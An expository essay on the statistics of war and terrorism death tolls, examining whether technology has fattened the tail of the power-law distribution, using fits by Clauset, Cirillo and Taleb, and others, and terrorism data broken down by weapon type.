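# Does technological progress fatten the tails of violent death distributions?

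## What would it mean for the tail to get fatter?

Wars and terrorist attacks vary enormously in severity, the number of people one event kills. Most kill far fewer people than the worst, and a few account for most of the dead. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist, charted this pattern in the 1940s by sorting the violent conflicts of 1820 to 1945 by death toll into powers of ten. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman 2001) gives the counts from Richardson's later compilation: 188 conflicts with around 1,000 dead, 63 with around 10,000, 24 with around 100,000, five with around a million, and two, the world wars, with around ten million. With each tenfold increase in size, the number of conflicts falls to roughly a third.

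The tail of a distribution of violent deaths is its far end, where the largest and rarest events lie. Over the two centuries that the best war data cover, weapons went from muskets to nuclear missiles. One might suspect that the tail grew fatter over that time, meaning that the very largest events became more common relative to the merely large ones. Testing this requires a clear definition, because people use "a fatter tail" for several different changes, some of which would double the number of catastrophes without altering the tail's shape.

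### Height and war deaths

Adult height has a thin tail, so the average describes nearly everyone fairly well. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists the tallest and shortest men on record at 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8.

War deaths have a heavy tail. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) puts the median war between states since 1823 at 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War at 16,634,907, more than 2,100 times as many. Both figures come from the Correlates of War, a standard data set whose battle deaths include only military personnel and so understate a war's full toll. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset illustrates this kind of distribution by imagining that Americans' heights follow the same kind of law as war deaths but keep their real average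 of about 1.7 metres. Then 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass many tiny ones before meeting a single giant who changes the average.

Taleb (2020) gives a quicker test in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. If two strangers have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each, but if they have a combined fortune of $36 million, one of them most likely has nearly all of it. War deaths are like wealth in this respect, so two wars that together caused 17 million battle deaths were most probably one world war and one small war.

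### One exponent, three notations

The usual model for a tail this heavy is the power law, in which the frequency of events of size x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The number α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a slower fall and so a fatter tail. Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so researchers fit it only above some threshold, x_min, and let smaller events follow whatever pattern they like. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out methods for estimating both numbers. Above the threshold, the chance that an event reaches at least size x is

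P(x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

α − 1 is called the survival exponent because the formula gives the share of events that "survive" to size x. It is often easier to interpret than α. Clauset estimates that α = 1.53 for interstate wars, which makes the survival exponent 0.53. The share of wars above a given size therefore shrinks by a factor of 10^0.53, or about 3.4, for every tenfold increase in size. Richardson found a similar factor with much cruder tools.

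In extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and events beyond high thresholds, the shape parameter ξ measures how fat a tail is. A larger ξ means a fatter tail, and for a power law ξ equals 1/(α − 1). Cirillo and Taleb (2015) estimate a ξ of about 1.5 for the conflicts of the past 2,000 years in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*.

The notations are easy to confuse. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, write α for the survival exponent, as many people in finance and insurance do, so an "α of 1.5" implies a finite average in their paper and an infinite one in Clauset's. Gabaix, in *Power laws*, gives the same result for the sizes of American firms in both conventions. The frequency of firms falls with an exponent of 2.059, and the share of firms above a given size falls with an exponent of 1.059.

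The thickness of the tail also depends on what counts as an event. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* finds values of α mostly between 2.5 and 3.5 for deadly events within those two conflicts. That is a much thinner tail than the one for whole wars, but the two figures don't contradict each other because they measure different kinds of events.

| Quantity | As published | α | Survival exponent | ξ |
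|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths, interstate wars 1823–2003 (Clauset) | α = 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.53 | 1.89 |
| Battle deaths, interstate wars 1820–1997 (Cederman) | slope of −0.41 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 2.44 |
| All deaths, conflicts of the past 2,000 years (Cirillo and Taleb) | ξ = 1.50 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Deaths per event in Yemen and Syria (*Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria*) | α = 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.67 to 0.40 |
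| Mean becomes infinite at or below this α | | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance becomes infinite at or below this α | | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

### Why averages mislead when α is below 2

Every estimate of α for whole wars in the table is below 2, and a power law with α below 2 has an infinite mean. With α = 1.53, each tenfold band of war sizes is 3.4 times less probable than the band before it, but its wars kill ten times as many people. Each band therefore adds almost three times as many expected deaths as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

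The mean can be infinite only in the model. No war can kill more people than are alive, and Cirillo and Taleb rule out an infinite mean in reality for that reason. Chen and Wang, who list war sizes among their examples, argue that infinite-mean models often fit the observations better, and that capping them or using a thinner tail can produce misleading results. As long as the cap is far larger than any recorded event, the data look the same as they would without it.

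When a distribution has an infinite mean, the average of one sample is a poor guide to the average of the next. Newman explains that if someone repeated the same finite set of measurements many times, most of the averages would be modest, but occasionally one would have to be huge. In war data, a single event can greatly change the average. Clauset and colleagues count 38 interstate wars since 1946, with an average of 93,334 battle deaths. One more war on the scale of the Second World War would raise that average to about 517,000.

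Longer records do not solve the problem quickly, because they tend to contain larger extreme events. Newman derives a scaling rule in which the size of the largest event in a sample grows roughly as the number of events to the power 1/(α − 1). At α = 1.53, a sample with ten times as many wars would have a largest war about 77 times as big.

The sample average also usually comes out too low, because most samples lack the giant events that dominate the true mean. Cirillo and Taleb tried to correct for this by fitting a curve to the tail, with the world population as an upper limit, and computing the mean that the curve implies. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, after scaling every toll to the world population of 2015, the plain average is 17.7 million deaths and the corrected average is 36.9 million. A few decades without a giant war will lower an average even if nothing about war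 has changed, and Clauset warns that such swings can look just like a trend.

### Five changes and one worked example

If averages are unreliable, a claim about fatter tails has to be about the model that generates the wars. Technology could in principle change that model in several ways. The tail exponent could fall, which is the only one of these changes that fattens the tail in the strict sense. The scale could grow, so that every war kills more people by the same factor. Wars could start more often. The upper limit on an event's death toll could rise. Or a new kind of event, with its own rules, could join the old ones.

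Clauset's figures give a baseline for comparison. The data cover 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, of which 51 reached the threshold of 7,061 battle deaths. The Second World War had 2,356 times that many. Raising 2,356 to the power −0.53 gives 0.0163, so about 1.6% of the wars that reach the threshold should be at least that large. Since only 51 of the 95 wars reached the threshold, the chance for any given war is 0.0163 × 51/95, or about 0.9%.

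How often such a war should occur also depends on how often wars begin. Richardson proposed that wars begin according to a Poisson process, in which the chance of a new war is the same every year, whatever happened the year before. Clauset's tests support this. Ninety-five wars in 181 years is one every 1.91 years on average, though the gaps ran from zero to 18 years. Multiplying this onset rate by the 0.9% chance gives 0.46 wars of this size per century, or one every 217 years. The expected number under this model is 0.83 over the whole period, and one occurred.

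Clauset estimates that wars this large are more frequent, with one every 161 years. This estimate averages over many refits of the model to resampled versions of the record. Averaging raises the estimated risk because lowering α increases the risk by more than raising α by the same amount reduces it. The standard error on α is 0.07. Compared with α = 1.53, the chance of a war this large is 72% higher at 1.46 and 42% lower at 1.60. The comparisons below use the single fit, which is easier to follow.

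Lowering the exponent α from 1.53 to 1.43 raises the chance that a given war reaches 16.6 million battle deaths from 0.9% to 1.9%, a factor of 2.2. That is a large effect for a change not much bigger than the standard error. The factor rises steadily with the size of the war, from 1.3 at 100,000 deaths to 1.6 at a million and 3.3 at a billion, so the tail is fatter in the strict sense.

**A larger scale.** Suppose instead that every war killed twice as many people. The threshold would rise to 14,122, and the chance of reaching 16.6 million would rise by a factor of 2^0.53, or about 1.4. The same factor applies at every size above the new threshold. Gabaix states that, in general, multiplying a power-law quantity by a constant does not change its exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the line shifts to the right and keeps its slope.

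**A higher onset rate.** If wars began twice as often, the expected number of wars of every size would double, including the largest, though each war would be no more dangerous than before. The chance of seeing at least one war of 16.6 million deaths in a century would rise from 37% to 60%, which is less than double because some centuries would have two or more.

**A higher upper limit.** The ultimate limit on deaths is the world population, but the practical limit may be lower. Cirillo and Taleb observe that a war in ancient Italy could spread to Gaul but could not reach Australia, whereas modern weapons and connections put the whole population within reach. Raising a limit that is already far above recorded death tolls has little or no effect on the chance of wars of the sizes on record. If wars that would have exceeded the limit instead stop at it, raising it from 7.2 to 9 billion does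 not change the chance that a war reaches 16.6 million deaths. If such wars cannot happen, and smaller ones take up their share of the probability, that chance changes by about half a percent.

The same increase does raise Cirillo and Taleb's corrected mean, from 36.9 to 40.4 million. Raising a much lower limit would also change the probabilities. If wars above the limit are assumed to be impossible, moving it from 20 million to 200 million would make a war of 16.6 million deaths almost eight times as likely.

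**A new kind of event.** *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) gives that name to extreme events that come from a different population than the rest, typically because some amplifying mechanism is fully active only in them. In one of its examples, an experiment on epileptic seizures in rats, seizure energies followed a power law in nine animals given a low dose of a convulsant drug. In 19 animals given the highest dose they could tolerate, the power law remained, but there was also a separate group of unusually large seizures.

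Suppose a new kind of war broke out once every 500 years on average and always caused at least 16.6 million battle deaths. The rate of wars that large would rise from 0.46 to 0.66 per century, but the exponent for ordinary wars would not change.

The new kind of war might instead have a power-law tail fatter than the old one. By Gabaix's rule for combining power laws, the fatter tail eventually dominates, but this may happen only at very large sizes. If one war in a hundred were of this new kind, with the same threshold and a survival exponent of 0.33, the number of wars reaching 16.6 million deaths would rise by only about 4%. The new kind would outnumber the old only at death tolls thousands of times the world population.

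| Change | Chance that a given war reaches 16.6 million | Expected number per century | Share of million-death wars that reach 16.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88% | 0.46 | 23% |
| α falls from 1.53 to 1.43 | 1.90% | 1.00 | 30% |
| Scale doubles | 1.27% | 0.66 | 23% |
| Onset rate doubles | 0.88% | 0.92 | 23% |
| Upper limit rises from 7.2 to 9 billion | 0.88% | 0.46 | 23% |
| New kind of war, one per 500 years | 1.25% | 0.66 | 29% |

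Most people care about the expected number per century, but you can't tell from it what caused a change. Doubling the onset rate has nearly the same effect on it as cutting the exponent by 0.1, and doubling the scale has the same effect as adding the new kind of war. The last column is a better measure of whether the largest wars have become relatively more common, because changes in scale and onset rate don't affect it.

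Even there, the lower exponent and the new kind of war give almost the same figure, 30% and 29%. They differ clearly only at smaller sizes. Among wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths, 30% pass a million at the baseline. That share rises to 37% with the lower exponent, which changes the whole tail, but only to 31% with the new kind of war, which adds events at the far end. Telling 37% from 31% would take a great many large wars, and at the baseline only about two per century pass a million battle deaths.

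## How heavy is the tail of war deaths?

Richardson claimed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, which researchers now call Richardson's law, and that their onsets follow a Poisson process. He believed that such patterns held for deadly quarrels of every size, down to single murders, but most later work covers only wars. Together, the claims describe a stationary process, meaning that the rules for generating wars do not change over time. If technology had fattened the tail, the process would not be stationary, so Richardson's model is the baseline for detecting a change.

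Clauset checked the claim about onsets by comparing the gaps between 95 interstate wars with those that a Poisson process, which assumes a constant yearly chance of war, would produce. The p-value was 0.13. Researchers using these methods usually reject a model at 0.1 or below, so the Poisson process passed narrowly. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel obtained 0.39 with a similar test on 252 wars. The same three researchers also found strong evidence that wars began less often after 1950, so passing such a test does not prove that the onset rate stayed constant.

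The claim about sizes is harder to check because it depends on death tolls that historians dispute and on a fitting procedure that requires choosing where the tail begins.

### What the death tolls count

Most studies use the Correlates of War project's list of interstate wars. To be listed, a war must involve sustained combat between organised armed forces and cause at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months, and each participating state must either commit 1,000 troops or lose 100 people in battle (González-Val 2015, *War size distribution*). The project keeps separate lists of 190 wars within states and 162 colonial and imperial wars that states fought against non-state opponents abroad. All three lists are meant to record battle deaths, which are easier to count reliably than civilian deaths.

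The interstate list has a European slant. For the 19th and early 20th centuries, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised the opponents as states. As Spagat and colleagues point out, the list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none involving China before 1884, so it omits the Opium Wars. The first war on the list began in 1823, so the Napoleonic Wars are missing too. Some of the tolls are also doubtful. The toll for the Iran–Iraq war of 1980 to 1988, the third highest on the list, is probably at least twice the true number of battle deaths.

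Adding the project's other lists fills some gaps but mixes different kinds of deaths. The tolls for civil and colonial wars often look more like excess deaths, which include deaths from hunger and disease, than like battle deaths. The political scientist Kristian Gleditsch merged the lists and added wars that the recognition rule had excluded. His list is more complete, but it keeps the project's inconsistent tolls.

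Jason Lyall's Project Mars uses a different definition of war. It covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011, meaning wars in which armies fought each other directly and at least 500 people died on the battlefield. The opponents do not have to be recognised states. The dataset gives a low and a high estimate of the number killed in action in each war. Its main limitation is that it excludes purely guerrilla wars.

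Two Scandinavian projects offer finer detail over a shorter period. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) has yearly battle deaths for 1946 to 2008, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) has them from 1989 onwards. Both include conflicts with as few as 25 deaths, and the median civil war in the PRIO data has 684. Many of PRIO's yearly figures are a war's total divided by its length. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset and colleagues found no change in 44% of the year-to-year comparisons within civil wars, and they attribute much of that to this averaging. UCDP staff build their figures from news reports, and González-Val notes that the true toll is much more likely to be above UCDP's best estimate than below it.

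Coding choices like these can change the result of a statistical test. Zwetsloot (2018), in *Testing Richardson's Law*, examined 700,000 individual conflict events in 16 data sets and found that power laws fitted only some of the data sets. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, replied that many entries in such data combine several events. In the UCDP's event data for Angola, removing these entries, which make up 36% of the total, raises the p-value for a power law from 0.14 to 0.81.

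Death tolls for the Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China vary widely. Historians put the total dead in the tens of millions. Project Mars lists about 100,000 killed in action, and the Correlates of War list of civil wars has about 250,000 battle deaths. The Correlates of War list of interstate wars does not include the rebellion. Most of the difference comes from whether the toll includes civilians who starved or died of disease. Depending on the definition, the rebellion's death toll was either typical of a large war or comparable to those of the world wars.

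### How to fit the tail

The standard method comes from *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, where Clauset and colleagues set out to replace an older habit of drawing a histogram on logarithmic axes and running a straight line through it. They tested both approaches on 10,000 artificial values with a true α of 2.5. Lines through histograms gave values between about 1.2 and 1.5, with small error bars that gave no hint of the mistake. Their preferred method, maximum likelihood, gave 2.50. It picks the value of α that makes the observed data most probable:

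α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Here n is the number of wars at or above the threshold x_min, and x_i is the death toll of the i-th war. α is one plus the reciprocal of the average natural logarithm of x_i/x_min. For the interstate wars that average is about 1.89, which corresponds to a war 6.6 times the size of the threshold, or about 47,000 battle deaths. Larger wars would raise the average and so lower α.

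Because the formula uses logarithms, an error in one war's toll barely changes the estimate of α. Adding the Taiping Rebellion to the 51 interstate wars in Clauset's tail would leave α at 1.53 if its toll were 100,000 deaths, and lower it to 1.50 if the toll were 20 million. Halving the toll of the Iran–Iraq war would raise α by only 0.004. The estimate could be off by much more if the errors followed a pattern, such as historians undercounting the dead mainly in the largest wars or a list omitting mostly small ones.

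The standard error of α is roughly (α − 1)/√n. With 51 wars and an α of 1.53, that is 0.53/√51, or 0.07, so two standard errors either way gives a range of 1.38 to 1.68. Halving the error would require four times as many wars, which would take more than 500 years at the past rate.

This formula treats the threshold as known, but researchers have to estimate it too. Clauset and colleagues fitted 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measuring each by its battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries, and found an α of 1.7 with an error of 0.2. The formula would give an error of only 0.08 for the 70 wars in that tail. Their error is larger most likely because they refitted both α and the threshold to many resampled versions of the data.

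A threshold that is too low includes smaller wars that don't follow the power law, which biases α, while one that is too high discards useful data. To choose the threshold, researchers try each possible value, fit α to the wars above it, and measure the largest gap between the fitted curve and the observed share of wars above each size, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. They then use the threshold with the smallest distance. In a deliberately difficult test, this method needed about 1,000 values in the tail to work well, far more than any list of wars provides.

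A computer can fit a power law to any data, so the last step is a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the fit is believable. The researcher generates thousands of artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it, then repeats the whole fitting procedure on each one. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data lie from theirs.

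Clauset followed these steps and estimated an α of 1.53 for interstate wars. The p-value was 0.78, so data from a true power law would usually fit a power law worse than the real wars do. Spagat and colleagues repeated the exercise and estimated an α of 1.51 above 6,525 deaths, with a p-value of 0.63.

These p-values are weaker evidence than they seem, because small samples pass the test easily. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, samples of up to 100 values usually passed even when they came from a different distribution.

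### Estimates from other data

Other researchers have fitted the same kind of model to broader sets of conflicts. González-Val pooled the interstate, civil and colonial wars from the Correlates of War dataset. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) used Correlates of War, PRIO and UCDP data.

| Data | Threshold (battle deaths) | α | Source |
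|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 7,061 | 1.53 ± 0.07 | Clauset |
| Interstate wars, refitted | 6,525 | 1.51 | Spagat and colleagues |
| Interstate, civil and colonial wars, 1816–2007 | 9,540 | 1.74 | González-Val |
| All Correlates of War lists, 1816–2007 | 3,000 | 1.63 ± 0.03 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
| PRIO conflicts, 1946–2008 | 1,000 | 1.54 ± 0.06 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |
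| UCDP conflicts, 1989–2014 | 1,000 | 1.64 ± 0.07 | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti |

The estimates are fairly close together, and Cirillo and Taleb's figure for the past 2,000 years, equivalent to an α of 1.67, falls among them. But the agreement is partly a coincidence. The PRIO data contain 1,957 "events", far more than the number of wars since 1946, so each event is probably one year of one conflict. Similar values of α for conflict-years and for whole wars do not confirm either estimate.

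α is probably higher for the pooled wars because civil wars outnumber interstate wars but seldom become very large. The Correlates of War project has recorded 191 civil wars since 1946, with an average of 20,858 battle deaths, less than a quarter of the average for interstate wars. Pooling the two therefore adds many more wars to the lower part of the tail than to the far end.

The spread in these estimates matters far out in the tail. About one in 34 wars that reach the threshold would be at least 1,000 times as large as the threshold if α is 1.51, compared with about one in 166 if α is 1.74.

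Measuring deaths relative to population changes the estimate again. When González-Val divided each war's deaths by the population of the countries at war, α rose to 1.90. Clauset prefers absolute numbers, because dividing by a population assumes that everyone in it contributes equally to the violence. Dividing by the world's population would imply that doubling the number of Canadians makes a war in Yemen more violent.

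A longer record suggests that the tail might not be a single straight line on logarithmic axes. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi, 2018) examines Peter Brecke's catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000. The share of wars above a given size fell with a survival exponent of about 0.60 through the middle of the distribution and about 1.12 among the largest wars. These correspond to α values of 1.60 and 2.12, and an α above 2 would make the mean finite. The researchers fitted both lines by least squares, so the exact values may be unreliable. Still, we would expect the tail to steepen like this if war sizes followed some distribution other than a single power law.

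### Do other distributions fit as well?

The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. It also has a heavy tail, and over a limited range it can look almost straight on logarithmic axes. But it bends downwards and eventually falls faster than any power law, so its mean is always finite. Martelloni and colleagues found that a lognormal best fitted the raw death tolls in Brecke's catalogue, while a power law fitted the tolls divided by world population.

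Researchers often use a test by the economist Quang Vuong to compare how well two distributions fit the data. The test takes the ratio of the data's probability under one distribution to its probability under the other, then divides the logarithm of that ratio by how much it would vary by chance. A score near zero means that neither distribution fits clearly better. In the comparisons below, a positive score favours the power law, and a score is convincing only if it is around 2 or higher, or around -2 or lower.

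*Power-law distributions in empirical data* reports a score of −0.74 for a power law against a lognormal on 115 wars, which doesn't show which fits better. In the appendix to *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat and colleagues report −0.33 for the interstate wars. For Project Mars, they report 0.16 with the low estimates of deaths and 0.38 with the high ones. None of these results gives a reason to prefer a power law.

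The choice of method can greatly affect the conclusion, as two versions of a paper by González-Val show. In the earlier version, *War Size Distribution* (2014), González-Val fitted a regression line to the interstate wars and judged the lognormal a very poor fit, especially for the largest wars. The 2015 version used maximum likelihood and Vuong's test on the wider pool of wars. The lognormal still looked poor on the graph, but the test could not reject it.

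For the 115 wars, Vuong's test favoured the power law over the exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, with a score of 3.68. That is high enough to rule the exponential out. The scores for the interstate wars (1.6) and Project Mars (1.5) are too low to rule out a thin tail by themselves. But they are low because most of the evidence against the exponential comes from the two world wars, and Vuong's test gives low scores when a few observations dominate.

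A rough calculation shows that the tail of war deaths is heavier than exponential. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti count about 40 million deaths in all the Correlates of War lists combined. Even if all of them had occurred in Clauset's 51 large interstate wars, the average would be below 800,000 deaths per war. With an exponential tail and that average, the chance that any of the 51 wars would reach the size of the Second World War is less than one in ten million.

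Spagat and colleagues also compared a wider range of distributions using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a curve fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better. For the interstate wars, the generalized gamma, a flexible family of curves with three parameters, had the best score at 2,140. The power law came 11th with 2,174 and the lognormal 13th with 2,188. They cite a rule of thumb that a curve more than 14 points behind the best can be dismissed.

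However, that ranking covers all 95 wars, while the modern form of Richardson's law applies only to the tail. The comparison included the 44 wars below Clauset's threshold of 7,061 deaths, where Clauset had already found that the data curve away from a power law. The lognormal did even worse than the power law over the full range but matched it in the tail, which supports the view that the ranking doesn't reflect fit in the tail. The result is good evidence against a single power law for wars of all sizes, but it provides little evidence about wars above the threshold.

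The power law also did better on the broader Project Mars list. It ranked sixth with the low death estimates and fifth with the high ones, only 4.2 and 7.6 points behind the best curve. The 34-point gap for the interstate wars may therefore be partly due to which wars the interstate list includes.

The simplest theory of how wars grow is consistent with both a power law and a lognormal, so it can't help decide between them when statistical tests don't. If a war's yearly deaths rise and fall by random percentages, regardless of how large the war already is, the resulting sizes can follow either distribution, depending on details such as whether there is a minimum size. González-Val tested this kind of random growth on the UCDP data and could not reject it for most conflicts, although the deadliest ones tended to shrink.

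The tail of war deaths is certainly heavy, but its exact form is not established. An α of about 1.5 describes well how quickly interstate wars become rarer as battle deaths rise from roughly 7,000 to 17 million, the range the data cover. It does not show that the same slope continues for wars deadlier than the Second World War, where a power law and a lognormal that both fit the record could give very different risks.

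## Do deadlier weapons give terrorism a fatter tail?

Estimates for interstate wars are based on about 50 large wars, and the armies in each used many kinds of weapons at once. Terrorism records cover thousands of attacks and usually include the weapon used. If deadlier technology fattens the tail, attacks with deadlier weapons should have a smaller α.

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) made this comparison using the database of the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism. By June 2006 the database listed 28,445 attacks since 1968, of which 9,101 had killed at least one person. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three entries. The largest is New York, with 2,749 deaths.

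Clauset and colleagues estimated an α of 2.38 (standard error 0.06) for the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths. This tail is much thinner than war's. With each tenfold increase in deaths, terrorist attacks become about 24 times rarer, while interstate wars become only 3.4 times rarer. Unlike the estimates for whole wars, this α also implies a finite mean.

### Comparing weapons

The comparison by weapon counts casualties, meaning deaths plus injuries, so its exponents are not directly comparable with the 2.38 for deaths.

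| Weapon | Attacks with casualties | Threshold (casualties) | Attacks in the tail | α | Largest attack (casualties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1 | 19 | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 5,012 |
| Fire | 133 | 2 | 85 | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 1,200 |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 5 | 189 | 2.17 ± 0.09 | 5,010 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 5 | 744 | 2.37 ± 0.05 | 1,058 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 49 | 412 | 2.52 ± 0.07 | 5,213 |
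| Knives | 254 | 3 | 52 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 107 |

The two ends of the table fit the idea that technology fattens the tail, but the middle doesn't. Fire is a far older weapon than explosives but has a much fatter tail. The estimates for explosives and knives differ by less than half a standard error.

Explosives are deadlier than knives, and the difference is mainly in the scale of the casualty distribution. The fitted curves imply that an attack with explosives is roughly 40 times as likely as a knife attack to cause 49 or more casualties, and roughly 50 times as likely to cause 1,000 or more. The second figure requires extending the knife curve far beyond any recorded knife attack. Still, the ratio barely grows with size, as we would expect if explosives multiplied casualties at every size without changing the exponent.

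The history of explosives looks similar. The threshold above which casualties from explosives follow a power law was between 2 and 20 in the three decades before 1998, and 49 afterward. Clauset and colleagues suggest that changes in explosives technology may be responsible, but they did not test this. Tactics changed too, and suicide attacks with explosives caused 41 casualties on average, compared with 14 for other explosive attacks.

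A more basic problem with reading these exponents as effects of technology is that attackers choose their weapons. Someone who wants to kill one official may pick a gun, and someone who wants to kill a crowd may pick a bomb. Each weapon's exponent therefore reflects its users' aims as well as what the weapon can do.

### Sarin in Tokyo, airliners in New York

The estimate for chemical and biological weapons is based on only 19 attacks, and one of them accounts for 96% of the casualties. In that attack, on 20 March 1995, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released about 4.7 litres of sarin, a nerve agent it had made itself, in five Tokyo subway cars. The database records 12 deaths and 5,000 injuries.

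Bogen and Jones (2006), in *Risks of Mortality and Morbidity from Worldwide Terrorism*, traced the injury figure to an entry made two weeks after the attack. More than 5,500 people had gone to clinics, but well over 70% had no physical symptoms, and most of the rest had only a mild headache or constricted pupils. Bogen and Jones put the number with at least moderate injuries at 234.

That correction cuts the average for chemical and biological attacks from 274 casualties to about 23. It raises the exponent α only from 1.5 to about 1.55, because the estimate depends on logarithms, so the error doesn't explain why α is low. α mostly describes small attacks, which makes it poor evidence about the far end of the tail. The other 18 attacks caused 196 casualties between them, so at most three could have reached 49, where the fit for explosives begins.

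The nerve agent attack in Tokyo was one of the most technically advanced attacks on record, but it killed about as many people as an average suicide attack. Clauset and colleagues cite an average of 13 deaths for suicide attacks between 1980 and 2001. The sect could make a nerve agent but had no effective way to spread it.

In the attack on New York, by contrast, the hijackers seized the airliners with small blades, and the planes' speed and fuel and the height of the towers caused most of the deaths. The database lists the attack under "other". A comparison by weapon misses the technology that mattered, which belonged to the society under attack.

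Terrorism has a fatter tail in rich countries, as we would expect if modern targets make attacks deadlier. For attacks in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich nations, α was 2.02 ± 0.09 for casualties, compared with 2.51 ± 0.07 elsewhere. But Clauset and colleagues doubt that industry alone explains this. Eight of the 30 members had 84% of the attacks and 89% of the most severe ones, which suggests that politics matters too.

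### A model of planning and failure

Clauset and colleagues also proposed a simple mechanism that produces a power law. Suppose that the number of people an attack could kill grows exponentially with planning time, at a rate g. Suppose also that plans fail at a constant rate s, because the police arrest the plotters or the plotters give up. An attack needs a planning time of ln(x)/g to reach size x, and the share of plans that last for a time t is e^(−st). The share that reaches size x is therefore x^(−s/g), which is a power law with

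α = 1 + s/g

If the two rates are equal, α is 2. If states have a slight advantage over terrorists, α is slightly above 2, as it is in much of the data. An α of 2.38 would mean that the failure rate is 38% higher than the growth rate.

In this model, technology can move the exponent in either direction. Tools that help plotters turn planning time into deaths more quickly raise g and fatten the tail, while better surveillance raises s and thins it. Potential severity in the model also has an upper limit, which may depend on the weapon, so a new weapon could raise that limit.

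The evidence for the model is anecdotal. Planning for the 11 September attacks seems to have begun in 1996, whereas the London attack of 21 July 2005 was apparently a hasty copy of the bombings two weeks earlier, and none of its four main charges exploded. Models in which armed groups merge and split can produce similar exponents.

### The chance of an attack the size of 11 September

The α for ordinary attacks is of little use for estimating the risk of another attack like the one in New York unless that attack came from the same distribution, rather than being a new kind of event. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) examined this by using all the other attacks to estimate the probability of at least one attack of that size between 1968 and 2007.

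Their version of the database has 13,274 deadly attacks, of which 994 killed at least ten people. With an α of 2.4, the chance that an attack in this tail kills 2,749 or more is (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about one in 2,600. Over 994 attacks, the chance of at least one that deadly is 32%. The standard error on α is 0.1. An α of 2.3 would raise the chance to 49%, and an α of 2.5 would lower it to 20%.

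To include this uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack, refitted α and the threshold to 10,000 resampled versions of the remaining data (a bootstrap), and averaged the resulting chances. The average was 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%.

The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. With the threshold fixed at ten deaths, the power law put the chance at 30%, a stretched exponential at 19% and a lognormal at 11%. The last two curves both eventually fall faster than a power law. Vuong's test showed no significant difference in fit among the three. Clauset and Woodard concluded that the chance was somewhere between 11% and 35%, too high to call the attack an outlier.

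They also estimated the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021. At 2,000 deadly attacks per year, about the level of 2007, the estimate ranged from 19% with the lognormal to 46% with the power law. At 400 attacks per year it was 4% to 12%, and at 10,000 it was 64% to 94%. No attack that large occurred in that decade, but this hardly tests the models, because even at 46% no attack was the more likely outcome.

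International attacks appeared to have a heavier tail, with an α of 1.93 ± 0.04 and a 48% chance of an attack as deadly as the one in New York. This estimate uses attacks before 1998, when the database covered mainly international ones. But its threshold is a single death, which probably lowers α. In the full data, the share of attacks that kill ten or more implies an α of about 2.1 between one and ten deaths, compared with 2.4 above ten, so the threshold probably explains part of the gap between 1.93 and 2.4. The threshold matters even more for attacks in rich countries. Clauset and Woodard's estimate of the chance rose from 3% to 23% when they fixed the threshold at ten deaths instead of estimating it from the data.

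### Does the tail bend?

The journal printed six comments on the paper, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*. In the most damaging one, Reich and Porter (2013) left out the 11 September attacks and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, an extreme-value curve that can be fat-tailed, thin-tailed or bounded.

| Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | ξ | Chance of an attack the size of New York |
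|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 853 | 0.56 | 8.9% |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 | 1% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 | about 0 |

A ξ near zero means a thin tail, so on this analysis the New York attack of 11 September was an outlier. Reich and Porter doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to it. They compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where ordinary thunderstorms produce most of the data but tropical storms produce most of the extremes.

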